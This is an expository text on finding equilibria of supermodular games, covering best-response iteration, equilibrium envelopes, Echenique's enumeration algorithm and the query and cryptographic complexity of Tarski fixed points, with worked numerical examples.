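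Rounding payoffs can also destroy increasing differences. The beer example comes from a textbook by Carl and Heikkilä, who round profits down to whole numbers. Ranzato points out that the rounded game loses this property. When firm 2 charges 1.30 and firm 3 charges 1.80, raising firm 1's price from 1.30 to 1.35 adds 30 to its rounded profit. When firm 3 charges 1.85 instead, the same increase adds only 29, although the unrounded gain is larger, as increasing differences requires.

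In two-player games, one run can find both extreme equilibria. In *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices*, Olszewski (2021) starts player 1 at the lowest strategy and player 2 at the highest, and lets both revise simultaneously. Player 2's response to player 1's lowest strategy, player 1's response to that, and so on, form a round-robin run from the bottom. The responses that begin with player 2's highest strategy form a run from the top. The two runs don't affect each other, and each uses its own tie-breaking rule.

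For example, suppose two workers each choose an effort level from 0 to 9, and worker i receives min{x₁, x₂} − xᵢ²/4. Starting from (0, 9), worker 1's best response to 9 is 2 and worker 2's best response to 0 is 0, so the next profile is (2, 0). After that comes (0, 2), then (2, 0) again, and so on. The player-by-player minimum of these two profiles is (0, 0), the least equilibrium, and the maximum is (2, 2), the greatest. (Olszewski uses this game but gives the best response to 9 as 1. That is a slip, since an effort of 2 earns 1 and an effort of 1 earns only ¾.)

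### Starting somewhere else

Best responses may not converge from other starting points. Suppose firms 1 to 4 have adopted the standard and firm 5 has not, so the profile is 11110. Firm 4 sees three other adopters and wants to leave, while firm 5 sees four and wants to join. If both move at once, the profile becomes 11101, and both want to switch back. Simultaneous updating therefore alternates between these two profiles forever.

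Olszewski shows how to find the equilibria that enclose such a path. In a finite game, simultaneous updating from any starting point eventually repeats a cycle of profiles. Applying b repeatedly to the meet of these profiles leads down to an equilibrium, and applying highest best responses repeatedly to their join leads up to another. In the example, the meet of 11110 and 11101 is 11100 and their join is 11111. The meet and the join are already equilibria. When best responses are not unique, the lower bound uses the path of lowest best responses and the upper bound uses the path of highest ones.

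Neary studies what can happen when players revise one at a time in any order. He assumes that each player has two actions and is never indifferent, but says that all but one of his results extend to longer ordered lists of actions, one of them with a mild qualification. In his "contagion up" process, only players who want to raise their action may revise, and in "contagion down", only those who want to lower it may. Starting from a profile x, contagion up ends at a profile U(x) and contagion down at D(x). The order of moves doesn't affect either endpoint, because a player who wants to move up still wants to after others have moved up, and the same is true downwards.

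Running one process after the other always produces an equilibrium, although U(x) and D(x) need not be equilibria themselves. After contagion down ends, nobody who chooses 1 wants to switch to 0. Each upward move during contagion up only strengthens the other players' incentive to choose 1, so this remains true. When contagion up ends, nobody who chooses 0 wants to switch to 1 either, so U(D(x)) is an equilibrium. The same argument with the directions reversed shows that D(U(x)) is also an equilibrium.

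The result can depend on whether contagion down or contagion up comes first. Suppose only firms 4 and 5 have adopted, so the profile is 00011. If contagion down comes first, both firms leave, and contagion up then leads from 00000 to 11100. If contagion up comes first, firms 1, 2 and 3 join while firms 4 and 5 are still in, and the result is 11111.

These two equilibria are the lowest and highest that any sequence of single best responses from x can reach. Along any such sequence, players who choose 1 in D(x) or 0 in U(x) never want to switch from that choice. So any equilibrium z that the sequence reaches satisfies D(x) ≤ z ≤ U(x). Applying U to the first inequality gives U(D(x)) ≤ U(z) = z, and applying D to the second gives z ≤ D(U(x)). Both bounds can be reached, since each process is a sequence of best responses. Neary calls the interval between them the equilibrium envelope of x.

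At the bottom profile, contagion down changes nothing and contagion up leads to the minimal equilibrium. The envelope then contains a single point, so the order of moves does not matter from this starting point.

An equilibrium inside the envelope may be unreachable. In Neary's six-player network (links 1–6, 6–2, 2–3, 2–4 and 4–5, with a 60 per cent threshold), the envelope of 010111 contains all four equilibria (000000, 011110, 111001 and 111111), but players who start at 010111 can never reach 111001. Player 4 would have to switch to 0, which requires player 2 to switch first, and player 2 switches only if players 3 and 6 are both at 0. Once players 2, 3 and 4 are all at 0, none of them will switch back, whatever the other players do, so they cannot reach 111001, in which players 2 and 3 choose 1.

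The first move from 010111 can settle a great deal:

| First player to revise | Profile after the move | Lowest reachable equilibrium | Highest reachable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before any move) | 010111 | 000000 | 111111 |
| Player 3 | 011111 | 011110 | 111111 |
| Player 6 | 010110 | 000000 | 011110 |
| Player 1 | 110111 | 111111 | 111111 |

In each case the envelope shrinks. Neary proves that it can never grow, whichever players revise and even if several revise at once. So once a best response rules out an equilibrium as the envelope's lower or upper bound, that equilibrium stays ruled out. When firms 4 and 5 keep swapping places in the five-firm example, the envelope still runs from 11100 to 11111.

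The same processes find meets and joins in the lattice of equilibria. Contagion down from the player-by-player minimum of two equilibria y and z leads to the highest equilibrium below both. Nobody wants to move up from this minimum, since b(y ∧ z) ≤ y ∧ z, so contagion down ends at an equilibrium. Since D is monotone, any other equilibrium below both y and z lies below this one. In the network, the minimum of 011110 and 111001 is 011000. From there, player 2 switches to 0 and player 3 follows, so contagion down ends at 000000. Contagion up from the player-by-player maximum leads to the lowest equilibrium above both. Here the maximum is 111111, which is already an equilibrium.

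Neary also proves, for two-action games only, that whenever one equilibrium lies above another, some profile leads to the lower one under contagion down and to the higher one under contagion up. Such a profile can be found by starting at the higher equilibrium and lowering one player at a time, keeping each change only if contagion up still leads back there. With five firms, lowering firm 4 gives 11101, from which firm 4 would rejoin. Lowering firm 5 as well gives 11100, from which neither firm would rejoin, so the procedure stops at 11101. From that profile, the outcome depends on whether firm 4 joins before firm 5 leaves.

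### Finding all the equilibria

Runs from the bottom and the top do not find the equilibria in between. In *Finding all equilibria in games of strategic complements*, Echenique (2007) gives what he describes as the first non-trivial algorithm for finding every pure equilibrium. The algorithm repeats the run from the bottom on smaller and smaller versions of the game.

Suppose each player's strategies are whole numbers. We first find the minimal equilibrium e. In any other equilibrium z, at least one player i plays a strategy above eᵢ. So for each player i in turn, we remove i's strategies up to and including eᵢ, and every other player j's strategies below eⱼ. We then run the algorithm from the bottom of the restricted game. If zᵢ is above eᵢ, then z is still an equilibrium of this game, because removing strategies cannot create new ways to deviate. The run therefore ends at or below z.

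The end point m of a restricted run might not be an equilibrium of the original game, because player i might prefer a strategy that the restriction removed. The only removed strategy that needs checking is eᵢ, because the other players' strategies in m are at least as high as in e, so player i's lowest best response to them is at least eᵢ. If player i would not gain by returning to eᵢ, then m is an equilibrium, and the algorithm continues from m by raising the players' minimum strategies again. Otherwise, the algorithm discards m but still raises the minimum strategies and continues.

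With five firms, the algorithm first finds 11100. It then requires firm 4 to adopt and starts at 11110. Firm 5 joins, and the run ends at 11111. Firm 4 would lose ½ by leaving, so 11111 is an equilibrium. Requiring firm 5 to adopt gives the same result, and no firm has a higher strategy left to try, so 11100 and 11111 are the only equilibria.

How much less work the algorithm does than a brute-force search depends on the game. In the effort game with levels 0 to 9, the algorithm, as Olszewski describes it, quickly finds (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), then tries and rejects the other 63 profiles in which both workers choose at least 2. Its remaining advantage, Olszewski notes, is that it checks fewer possible deviations at each profile.

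Some games have too many equilibria to list. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* points out that the number of pure equilibria in its network games generally grows exponentially with the number of players. For example, in a game with 20 separate pairs of players, where each player wants to choose 1 only if their partner does, each pair can settle on 00 or 11, which gives 2²⁰ equilibria, more than a million. Iteration from the bottom starts with everyone at 0 and finds the minimal equilibrium in a single round, because no player wants to switch to 1.

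Ranzato generalises the restriction step in Echenique's algorithm using abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing computer programs without running them. The technique replaces exact values with coarser ones while keeping the conclusions correct. For example, just the signs of 3 and −2 show that their product is negative. Ranzato applies this to games by keeping only some of each player's strategies and asking when the least and greatest equilibria of the smaller game are upper bounds on those of the original.

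Removing strategies arbitrarily does not guarantee this. In the game with strategies 1 to 6, whose least equilibrium is (2, 3), suppose player 1 keeps {3, 5, 6} and player 2 keeps {2, 6}. The least equilibrium of the smaller game is (3, 2), which is not above (2, 3). Player 2's best response to player 1's strategy 3 was also 3, but player 2 no longer has that strategy and moves down to 2.

Ranzato's condition rules this out. It requires that, for every profile that remains, each player has kept the join of their highest best response in the original game and their lowest best response in the smaller one. (If one of the two is higher, that is their join.) The condition holds if each player keeps every strategy above some minimum, as in Echenique's algorithm. It also holds if player 2 keeps {4, 6} in the example above, and the smaller game then has only one equilibrium, (5, 4).

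In the beer example, Ranzato removed most of the low prices and a few intermediate ones for firm 1. The run from the bottom then reached the same equilibrium with 6 best-response calculations instead of 12, and each calculation compared fewer prices. However, checking the condition takes 6 more calculations, which brings the total back to 12. Because best responses rise, the check needs only each firm's highest best response to its rivals' lowest and highest remaining prices.

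A second method keeps every strategy but rounds up the rivals' strategies before each player responds to them. Because best responses increase with rivals' strategies, rounding up never lowers them, so the resulting least equilibrium is at or above the true one without any further condition. Ranzato tested this on two firms that each set two prices between 1.5 and 2.5, rounding rivals' prices up at the third decimal place. Iterating from the bottom took 16 calculations, and each price was within 0.0001 of its exact least-equilibrium value. By the same argument, rounding down gives a lower bound, so running the method once with each kind of rounding would give bounds on both sides of the true least equilibrium.

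## How many steps does it take, and when does it stop being easy?

The running time of iteration from the bottom depends on the number of rounds and the work of computing best responses in each round. When every choice has only a few levels, the run is short even with thousands of players. When choices lie on a very fine grid, the run can be impractically long, and no general method avoids this.

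### Counting the rounds

Let d be the number of coordinates, meaning all the players' choice variables together, and let each coordinate take one of N levels, numbered 1 to N. The run starts with every coordinate at 1. No coordinate ever falls, and the run stops at the first round that changes nothing, so every earlier round raises at least one coordinate by at least one level. The sum of the coordinates starts at d and cannot exceed dN. The run therefore reaches the minimal equilibrium after at most

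dN − d = d(N − 1)

rounds, and one more round confirms that nobody wants to move. If the coordinates have different numbers of levels, the bound is the sum of (levels − 1) over all coordinates.

With two actions per player, N is 2 and the bound equals the number of players, since each player can switch from 0 to 1 only once. In the five-firm example the bound is 5, and the run reaches 11100 after 3 rounds. A game with 10,000 such players has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ profiles, a number with 3,011 digits, but the run takes at most 10,000 rounds. Each round compares two payoffs for each player, so the worst case is about 100 million comparisons. A program can do far less work by rechecking a player only after someone who affects that player has switched. With this method, if players on a network respond to the number of neighbours who act, the total work grows only with the number of players and links. The estimated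 games discussed later involve thousands of yes-or-no decisions, so they are easily small enough to solve this way.

Neary points out that from any starting profile of a two-action game with n players, some sequence of at most 2n best responses, made one player at a time, leads to an equilibrium. At most n players move down, and then at most n move up.

### The cost of one best response

Computer scientists usually count queries, where one query is one evaluation of the best-response map at one profile. Each query counts as a single step, however much work the best response takes to compute. If a player chooses one of N levels, that work is at most N payoff evaluations. But a retail chain choosing which of 30 towns to open stores in has 2³⁰ possible plans, more than a billion, and a program that compared them all in every round would be very slow.

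Supermodularity in the player's own strategy removes this difficulty. Maximising a supermodular function f is the same as minimising the submodular function −f. With m yes-or-no choices, the plans are the corners of an m-dimensional cube. In 1983, László Lovász showed how to extend a submodular function from the corners to a convex function on the whole cube. Convex functions are easy to minimise because every local minimum is a global one, and a simple rounding rule turns the solution into a corner that is an optimal plan.

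*A Faster Strongly Polynomial Time Algorithm for Submodular Function Minimization* (Ene and Nguyen, 2026) gives the fastest method of this kind whose running time does not depend on the size of the payoffs. For m towns, it needs on the order of m² log m payoff evaluations, while earlier polynomial-time methods of this kind needed about m³. Doubling the number of towns squares the number of plans but multiplies the number of evaluations by only a little more than four.

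The run from the bottom needs the lowest best response, but the minimisation may return a different one. If payoffs are whole numbers, a penalty of 1/(m + 1) for each store the chain opens solves this. The penalties add up to less than 1, so an inferior plan still has a lower payoff than any best plan. Among the best plans, the one with the fewest stores now has the highest payoff. It is the lowest best response, because every other best plan contains it. The penalised payoff is still supermodular.

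Suppose a game has d yes-or-no variables in total, divided among the players in any way. The run takes at most d rounds, plus one to confirm the result, and each round involves one maximisation per player. The total number of payoff evaluations therefore grows no faster than d³ log d.

This argument fails if the chain's stores take customers from each other, so that its payoff is not supermodular in its own plan. A method that can only evaluate payoffs may then have to try all 2ᵐ plans, because any untried plan could be the best.

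### How general games compare

Suppose two players have 1,000 strategies each and a table lists their payoffs. If the game is supermodular, the run from the lowest strategies takes at most 1,998 rounds, plus one to confirm the equilibrium. In a general two-player game, the players may have to randomise in equilibrium, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the right probabilities.

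Dang, Qi and Ye, in *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular Games*, contrast the two cases. Finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any complete problem in the class would give one for every problem in the class. Deciding whether such a game has a second equilibrium is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP.

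In a supermodular game with a payoff table, we can answer both questions with the runs from the bottom and the top. If the two runs end at the same point, that point is the only equilibrium, pure or mixed, because mixed equilibria also lie between the two end points.

### A slow climb

Let two players each choose a whole number from 1 to N. Player 1 wants to match player 2, and player 2 wants to be one level above player 1, or at N if player 1 is already there. Their payoffs are

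u₁ = −(x₁ − x₂)² and u₂ = −(x₂ − min{x₁ + 1, N})².

The game is supermodular, because each player's target never falls when the other's choice rises. Its only equilibrium is (N, N), since at any lower matching pair player 2 would want to move up. The run from the bottom goes through

(1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3), …

Only one player moves in each round, and only by one level, so the run takes 2(N − 1) rounds to reach (N, N). This equals the bound d(N − 1) for d = 2. Taking turns is about twice as fast.

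At a million rounds per second, 2(N − 1) rounds take about 2 milliseconds for N = 1,000, 23 days for N = 10¹² and 63 years for N = 10¹⁵. The description of the game consists of two short formulas and the number N. Each extra digit of N adds one symbol to the description but multiplies the number of rounds by about ten, so the running time is exponential in the number of digits. The run is slow only relative to a succinct description, such as a formula or a short program. A table of payoffs would have N² entries for each player, which is far more than the number of rounds when N is large.

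Skipping part of the climb can make us miss the minimal equilibrium. Suppose we try (500, 500) and find that no player wants to move down and one wants to move up. By Tarski's theorem, the game has an equilibrium at or above (500, 500). But it could also have one below, in which case we would have skipped the minimal equilibrium.

### Why the climb can be unavoidable

Etessami and colleagues, in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*, prove that finding the least fixed point can take on the order of N queries even in one dimension. If a function f on the levels 1 to N sends N to itself and each lower level x to either x or x + 1, then f is monotone, because f(x) ≤ x + 1 ≤ f(x + 1). Its least fixed point is the lowest level that f sends to itself.

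Suppose an algorithm has queried some levels x below N, and each time the answer was x + 1. These answers don't determine whether any unqueried level below N is a fixed point. So in the worst case the algorithm must query all N − 1 levels below the top.

With d coordinates, the number of queries needed is on the order of dN. A chain of profiles that starts at the bottom and raises one coordinate by one level at each step contains d(N − 1) + 1 profiles, and f can either leave each one in place or move it to the next. Every profile off the chain can move to a place on it that doesn't depend on those choices, so queries there give no information about them. Iteration from the bottom is therefore, up to a constant factor, the best possible method for finding the least fixed point of a monotone map by queries alone.

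These functions correspond to supermodular games. Let player 1 choose x and player 2 choose y, with payoffs

u₁ = −(x − y)² and u₂ = −(y − f(x))².

Player 1 copies player 2, and player 2 plays f(x) when player 1 plays x. The equilibria are exactly the pairs (x, x) with f(x) = x, so the minimal equilibrium gives the least fixed point of f. The slow climb is the case where f raises every level below N by one.

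#### The reduction from satisfiability

If an algorithm can read the formula for the payoffs, the query argument does not apply, and the algorithm might find a shortcut in the formula. Etessami and colleagues show that a shortcut that always worked would also solve the satisfiability problem, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes it true.

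Take a formula with n variables and let the levels run from 0 to 2ⁿ. The n binary digits of each level below 2ⁿ give an assignment, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Define f(x) = x if assignment x makes the formula true and f(x) = x + 1 otherwise, and let f(2ⁿ) = 2ⁿ. Computing f at any level is quick because it only requires substituting the digits into the formula.

For example, take the formula "p and (q or r)", with levels 0 to 8.

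| Level | p, q, r | Formula | f(level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 000, 001, 010, 011 | false | next level |
| 4 | 100 | false | 5 |
| 5 | 101 | true | 5 |
| 6 | 110 | true | 6 |
| 7 | 111 | true | 7 |
| 8 | none | none | 8 |

The least fixed point is 5, the first assignment that makes the formula true. For a formula that is never true, such as "p and not p", the only fixed point is the top level. So the minimal equilibrium of the corresponding copying game is below the top exactly when the formula is satisfiable. With 100 variables, the run from the bottom might have to go through about 10³⁰ levels.

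Computing the minimal equilibrium is therefore NP-hard for succinctly described games, even with two players each choosing a single number. Checking a proposed answer is also hard. One evaluation of each player's best response shows whether the top profile is an equilibrium, but showing that it is the minimal one means proving that no assignment makes the formula true. The top profile is always an equilibrium of these games, so the same construction makes it hard to decide whether an equilibrium is unique. Dang and colleagues prove that this problem is co-NP-hard for monotone functions and for supermodular games. They also show that any method that can only query a monotone function needs on the order of N₁ + … + N_d queries to decide uniqueness, where Nᵢ is the number of levels of coordinate i, and that randomising does not help.

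These are worst-case results, and a particular game may have structure that makes the problem easy. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) studies a supermodular game in which n agents exchange data. Its algorithm settles one agent's choice at a time and finds the greatest equilibrium in O(n²) time. Finding the minimal equilibrium takes no longer. Even without a special algorithm, the bound d(N − 1) is often loose. For Ranzato's three beer firms with 27 prices each, the bound is 78 rounds, but his round-robin run needed only 12 best-response calculations.

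### Finding any equilibrium by binary search

In the satisfiability games, the top profile is always an equilibrium, so finding one is trivial. Only the minimal equilibrium is hard to find. When a game has few coordinates, binary search can also find some equilibrium quickly, even on a very fine grid.

In one dimension, the search starts by querying the middle level m. If f(m) = m, then m is a fixed point and the search ends. If f(m) > m, then every level x at or above f(m) satisfies f(x) ≥ f(m), because f is monotone. So f maps the levels from f(m) to the top into themselves, and by Tarski's theorem they include a fixed point. If f(m) < m, the same is true of the levels from the bottom to f(m). Each query at least halves the range, so about log₂ N queries are enough for N levels, or about 20 for a million.

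For the formula above, the search first tries level 4. Since f(4) = 5, it continues with levels 5 to 8, tries 7 and stops there. Level 7 is a fixed point, but the least one is 5.

With d coordinates, the search becomes recursive:

1. Fix the last coordinate at its middle level m.
2. Find a fixed point of the map on the other d − 1 coordinates by the same method.
3. Check where f sends the last coordinate at that point. If it stays at m, the point is a fixed point of the whole map. If it rises, continue with the profiles above the image of the point, and if it falls, continue with those below.

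In Dang and colleagues' algorithm, each of the roughly log₂ N steps in the last coordinate requires solving a problem with one fewer coordinate, so the total is on the order of (log N)ᵈ queries.

In a game, the player with the most choice variables adds nothing to the exponent, because one query gives this player's best response once the others' strategies are fixed. Etessami and colleagues use this to reduce the exponent from d to d′, the number of the other players' coordinates. If two players each choose one number, d′ is 1. In the slow climb, we can guess player 1's level m, compute player 2's response to it, and then player 1's response to that. The result is m + 1, so the next guess must be higher. With a million levels, about 20 guesses lead to (N, N), whereas the run from the bottom takes 1,999,998 rounds. Since the equilibrium is unique, it is also the minimal one. Anyone who can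 prove in advance that a game has only one equilibrium can use binary search in this way.

Recursive binary search loses its advantage over iteration as the number of coordinates, d, grows. With N = 1 million levels per coordinate and constant factors ignored, its bound of (log₂ N)ᵈ steps is about 3.2 million for d = 5, below iteration's bound of about 5 million. For d = 6, the bounds are about 64 million for binary search and 6 million for iteration. Iteration also finds the minimal equilibrium, so there is no reason to prefer recursive binary search on such a grid with six or more coordinates.

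### Why a polynomial-time method seemed possible

Finding an equilibrium of a supermodular game is essentially the same as finding a fixed point of a monotone map on a grid, which computer scientists call the Tarski problem. The best-response map turns any such game into a Tarski problem, and the copying game turns any Tarski problem into a game. If the grid has d coordinates, each of the two players in the copying game chooses d numbers.

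Etessami and colleagues prove that the Tarski problem belongs to two classes of search problems. One is PLS ("polynomial local search"), which contains problems solvable by improving a solution step by step until no improvement is possible. Iteration from the bottom works this way. It moves from each profile x with x ≤ f(x) to f(x), and the sum of the coordinates measures progress. The number of steps can still be exponential.

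The other class is PPAD. To show that the Tarski problem belongs to it, the proof extends f to a continuous function by interpolating between grid points. This function has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, the fixed-point theorem behind Nash's existence proof. If the point lies on the grid, it is a fixed point of f. Otherwise, the function's value there is interpolated from neighbouring grid points. Let v be the lowest of these and u the highest. Monotonicity implies f(v) ≤ v and f(u) ≥ u, so f has a fixed point at or below v and another at or above u. The search continues in the smaller of these two regions. Each step at least halves the number of remaining profiles, so the procedure needs only polynomially many Brouwer fixed points.

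Finding some equilibrium of a succinctly described supermodular game is no harder, up to polynomial factors, than finding a mixed equilibrium of a general two-player game from its payoff table. It is also very unlikely to be NP-hard, since that would imply NP = co-NP. For several years a polynomial-time algorithm therefore seemed possible. Such an algorithm would have had large consequences, because several old problems reduce to the Tarski problem. One is computing the value of Condon's simple stochastic games, in which two opponents and chance move a token around a network. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for this problem.

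### How the number of queries grows with the number of coordinates

Etessami and colleagues proved that any algorithm, even a randomised one, needs on the order of (log N)² queries in two dimensions, which matches recursive binary search. But (log N)ᵈ is not the best possible for every d, as this result had suggested it might be. In three dimensions, John Fearnley, Dömötör Pálvölgyi and Rahul Savani found an algorithm that also needs only (log N)² queries, up to a constant factor. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) achieved the same in four dimensions in *The Mystery Deepens*.

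Recursive binary search finds a fixed point of the other coordinates in the middle slice, where the last coordinate is fixed at m, but it needs only the direction in which to continue. Finding just that direction saves queries. Any profile x in the slice with f(x) ≥ x or f(x) ≤ x gives a direction, because f then maps the set of profiles above x, or the set below x, into itself. In four dimensions the slice has three free coordinates, and Chen, Li and Yannakakis find such a profile with on the order of log N queries. Repeating this for each of the log N steps in the last coordinate takes on the order of (log N)² queries in total.

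For general d, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, narrowed the range in October 2026. For every d ≥ 3, the number of queries is, up to constant factors, at most

5ᵈ (log N)^⌈log₂ d⌉

and at least

(log N)^(½⌈log₂ d⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Doubling the number of coordinates therefore adds 1 to the exponent in the upper bound, whereas in recursive binary search it doubles the exponent. The algorithm achieves this by reducing each search to a series of searches with fewer than half as many coordinates. The lower bound holds for randomised algorithms that always return a fixed point, even when the fixed point is unique. Chen and colleagues found both results in extensive discussions with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol.

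The lower bound rules out any algorithm whose number of queries is polynomial in both d and log N. *Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds* (Liu and Wang, 2026) independently proves that no single power of log N is enough for deterministic algorithms in all dimensions. The proof starts with the problem of finding a hidden threshold among many positions, where each comparison with the threshold normally takes one query. It then gives every position its own monotone map and reveals the result of the comparison only at that map's unique fixed point. An algorithm must then solve a whole fixed-point problem for each comparison, so the numbers of queries multiply.

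This is hard to build into a single monotone map, because an answer at one profile normally restricts the answers at all profiles above and below it. Liu and Wang pair each map with its mirror image, so that if one possible fixed point is higher than another in one half, it is lower in the other half. The possible fixed points are then all incomparable, and an answer at one of them gives no information about the others. Each repetition of the construction raises the number of dimensions from d to 4d + 1 and the exponent by 1. Starting from the squared bound in two dimensions, this gives an exponent of 3 in nine dimensions, 4 in 37 and 5 in 149.

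Zólomy (2026), in *The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem is Ω(log³ n)-Hard*, needs only three times as many dimensions for each extra power, which gives an exponent of 3 in six dimensions. Combining these results gives the following picture for deterministic algorithms, with constant factors that may depend on d:

| Coordinates of the monotone map | Queries to find any fixed point |
|---|---|
| 1 | log N |
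| 2 to 4 | (log N)² |
| 5 | between (log N)² and (log N)³ |
| 6 to 10 | (log N)³ |

For a game, the relevant number is d′, which leaves out the player with the most variables. This is because that player's best response can be calculated from the others' strategies. The others' best responses then define a monotone map of their strategies alone, and every fixed point of this map gives an equilibrium.

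The new upper bound has little practical use for large d. With 16 coordinates and a million levels, the factor 5¹⁶ alone is about 150 billion, while iteration from the bottom takes at most 16 million rounds. The bound also applies only to the number of queries, with no limit on the computation between them.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Classical and Quantum Query Lower Bounds for Finding Tarski Fixed Points*, prove that when the number of coordinates d exceeds some fixed power of the number of levels N, the number of queries needed to find even one equilibrium is at least of order d times a small positive power of N. Their bounds also apply to quantum computers. For two levels per coordinate, Simina Brânzei, Reed Phillips and Nicholas Recker showed earlier that on the order of d queries are necessary. Iteration from the bottom achieves this, so for monotone maps with two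 levels per coordinate, finding the least fixed point takes no more queries than finding any fixed point, up to a constant factor.

### When the algorithm can read the formulas

Query bounds do not rule out a faster algorithm that examines the formulas or program describing a game. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (November 2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, showed that if any of several cryptographic assumptions holds, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a fixed point of every succinctly described monotone map. By the equivalence above, under the same condition, no polynomial-time algorithm finds even one equilibrium of every succinctly described supermodular game.

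In their proof, Batziou and colleagues start from the problem of finding the end of a very long line. A program computes the next and previous points on the line, and a counter that rises along it. With an n-bit counter, walking the line can take 2ⁿ steps. They turn this problem into nested binary searches for checkpoints along the line, then build the searches into a monotone map, much as in the October lower bound. More checkpoints mean fewer nested searches, but each search covers a wider range. With the best balance, the map's description has length about 2 to the power of a multiple of √n. A polynomial-time algorithm for the Tarski problem would therefore find the end of the line in roughly that time, far less than 2ⁿ.

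Several cryptographic assumptions imply that this is impossible. One pair is that "learning with errors", a problem about solving noisy linear equations, is hard, and that nobody can greatly speed up a long series of repeated squarings. Under a different pair, which also includes the repeated squaring assumption, the time needed for a description of M bits is at least about M^(c log M), for some constant c. This quasi-polynomial bound grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

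These results depend on unproved assumptions, and related conjectures have failed. Batziou and colleagues note the recent failure of the exponential time hypothesis for 3SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability. Under that hypothesis, solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Its failure does not contradict their assumptions, but it affects how to interpret the NP-hardness of finding the minimal equilibrium. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, but does not imply that exponential time is necessary.

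### Choosing a method

For someone solving a game, the number of levels matters more than the number of players. If d(N − 1) is manageable, iteration from the bottom is the natural choice, since it finds the minimal equilibrium and needs no further assumptions. If the grid is too fine for that but d′ is small, binary search quickly finds some equilibrium z. The minimal equilibrium lies at or below z, and a partial run from the bottom gives a lower bound on it. If the two bounds meet, z is the minimal equilibrium; otherwise, closing the gap may take as long as the full iteration from the bottom.

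The table assumes that each best response is quick to compute.

| Type of game | Minimal equilibrium | Any equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Few levels, any number of coordinates | Easy: at most d(N − 1) rounds from the bottom | Easy: the same run finds one |
| Fine grid, few coordinates | Up to order dN queries; NP-hard for succinctly described games | Easy: at most order (log N)^d′ queries by binary search |
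| Fine grid, many coordinates | Up to order dN queries; NP-hard for succinctly described games | No method with polynomially many queries in d and log N; no polynomial-time algorithm for succinctly described games under cryptographic assumptions |

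## Does the method work with continuous strategies, private information or several periods?

On a finite grid, iteration from the bottom always stops at the minimal equilibrium. If players can choose any number in an interval, the iteration may never stop, and its limit is guaranteed to be an equilibrium only under a continuity condition. The method usually still works with private information, but it often fails when players observe and react to each other's earlier moves.

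### Continuous strategies

Suppose two firms with no costs set prices between 0 and 5, and firm i sells 10 − 2pᵢ + pⱼ units. Its profit is pᵢ(10 − 2pᵢ + pⱼ). The cross derivative is 1, so the game is supermodular, and firm i's best response is (10 + pⱼ)/4.

| Round | Both prices, starting from 0 | Both prices, starting from 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 3.125 | 3.438 |
| 3 | 3.281 | 3.359 |
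| 4 | 3.320 | 3.340 |

Both runs converge to 10/3, the solution of p = (10 + p)/4. Each round cuts the remaining distance to a quarter, because the best response has slope ¼. Neither run reaches 10/3 exactly, but after ten rounds they are less than 0.000005 apart, and every equilibrium lies between them. Milgrom and Roberts show that price games with linear demand have only one equilibrium even when the firms differ.

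Other games can converge far more slowly. Let one player copy the other, who plays

f(x) = (1 − δ)x + δ

in response to x, where both choose numbers in [0, 1] and δ is a small positive number. The only fixed point is 1, and each application of f multiplies the distance to it by 1 − δ. With δ equal to one millionth, getting from 0 to within 0.01 of the equilibrium takes about 4.6 million applications. A smaller δ makes it take longer still, so no bound on the number of rounds holds for all games.

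The same example shows that a small step does not mean an equilibrium is near. At 0, f moves the strategy by only a millionth, so a program that stops at changes of that size would stop immediately, at the opposite end of the interval from the only equilibrium. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* distinguishes finding a point that f moves by at most ε from finding a point close to an actual fixed point, which is generally harder. The first takes at most about dN/ε rounds when each of d coordinates ranges from 1 to N, because some coordinate rises by more than ε in every round until such a point is reached, and the coordinates can rise by only d(N − 1) in total.

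A bound on how strongly players react solves this problem. Suppose that when strategies change, best responses change by at most s times as much, with s below 1. Then the remaining distance to the equilibrium is at most s/(1 − s) times the last step. The factor s/(1 − s) is ⅓ in the price game and about a million in the slow example.

Without such a bound, one can look for a profile z with b(z) ≤ z. Any such profile lies at or above the minimal equilibrium. In the price game, the best response to 3.34 is 3.335, so the equilibrium price is at most 3.34. The fourth round from the bottom gives a lower bound of 3.320.

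### Why continuity matters

When best responses jump, the iteration can converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. Let f(x) = (x + ½)/2 for x below ½, and f(x) = (x + 1)/2 from ½ up to 1. This function is monotone. Starting from 0, the iteration gives

0, ¼, ⅜, 7/16, …

and tends to ½. But f(½) = ¾, so ½ is not a fixed point. The only fixed point is 1, which is also the only x with f(x) ≤ x, so Tarski's formula gives the right answer where the iteration does not.

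This can happen in a supermodular game. The earlier copying game has payoffs −(x − y)² and −(y − f(x))². Each payoff is continuous in the player's own strategy, so a minimal equilibrium exists, at (1, 1), but player 2's payoff jumps as x reaches ½.

Milgrom and Roberts rule out such jumps by assuming that payoffs are continuous in the other players' strategies. They argue that if the limit of the run were not an equilibrium, some player would gain by deviating from it. By continuity, the same deviation would already have been profitable late in the run, which is impossible because the player was choosing best responses. In the example, player 2 gains by moving from ½ to ¾ when x is exactly ½, but not when x is just below ½. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* states that iteration from the bottom converges to the least fixed point on continuous domains,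 but this requires a continuity condition as well as monotonicity.

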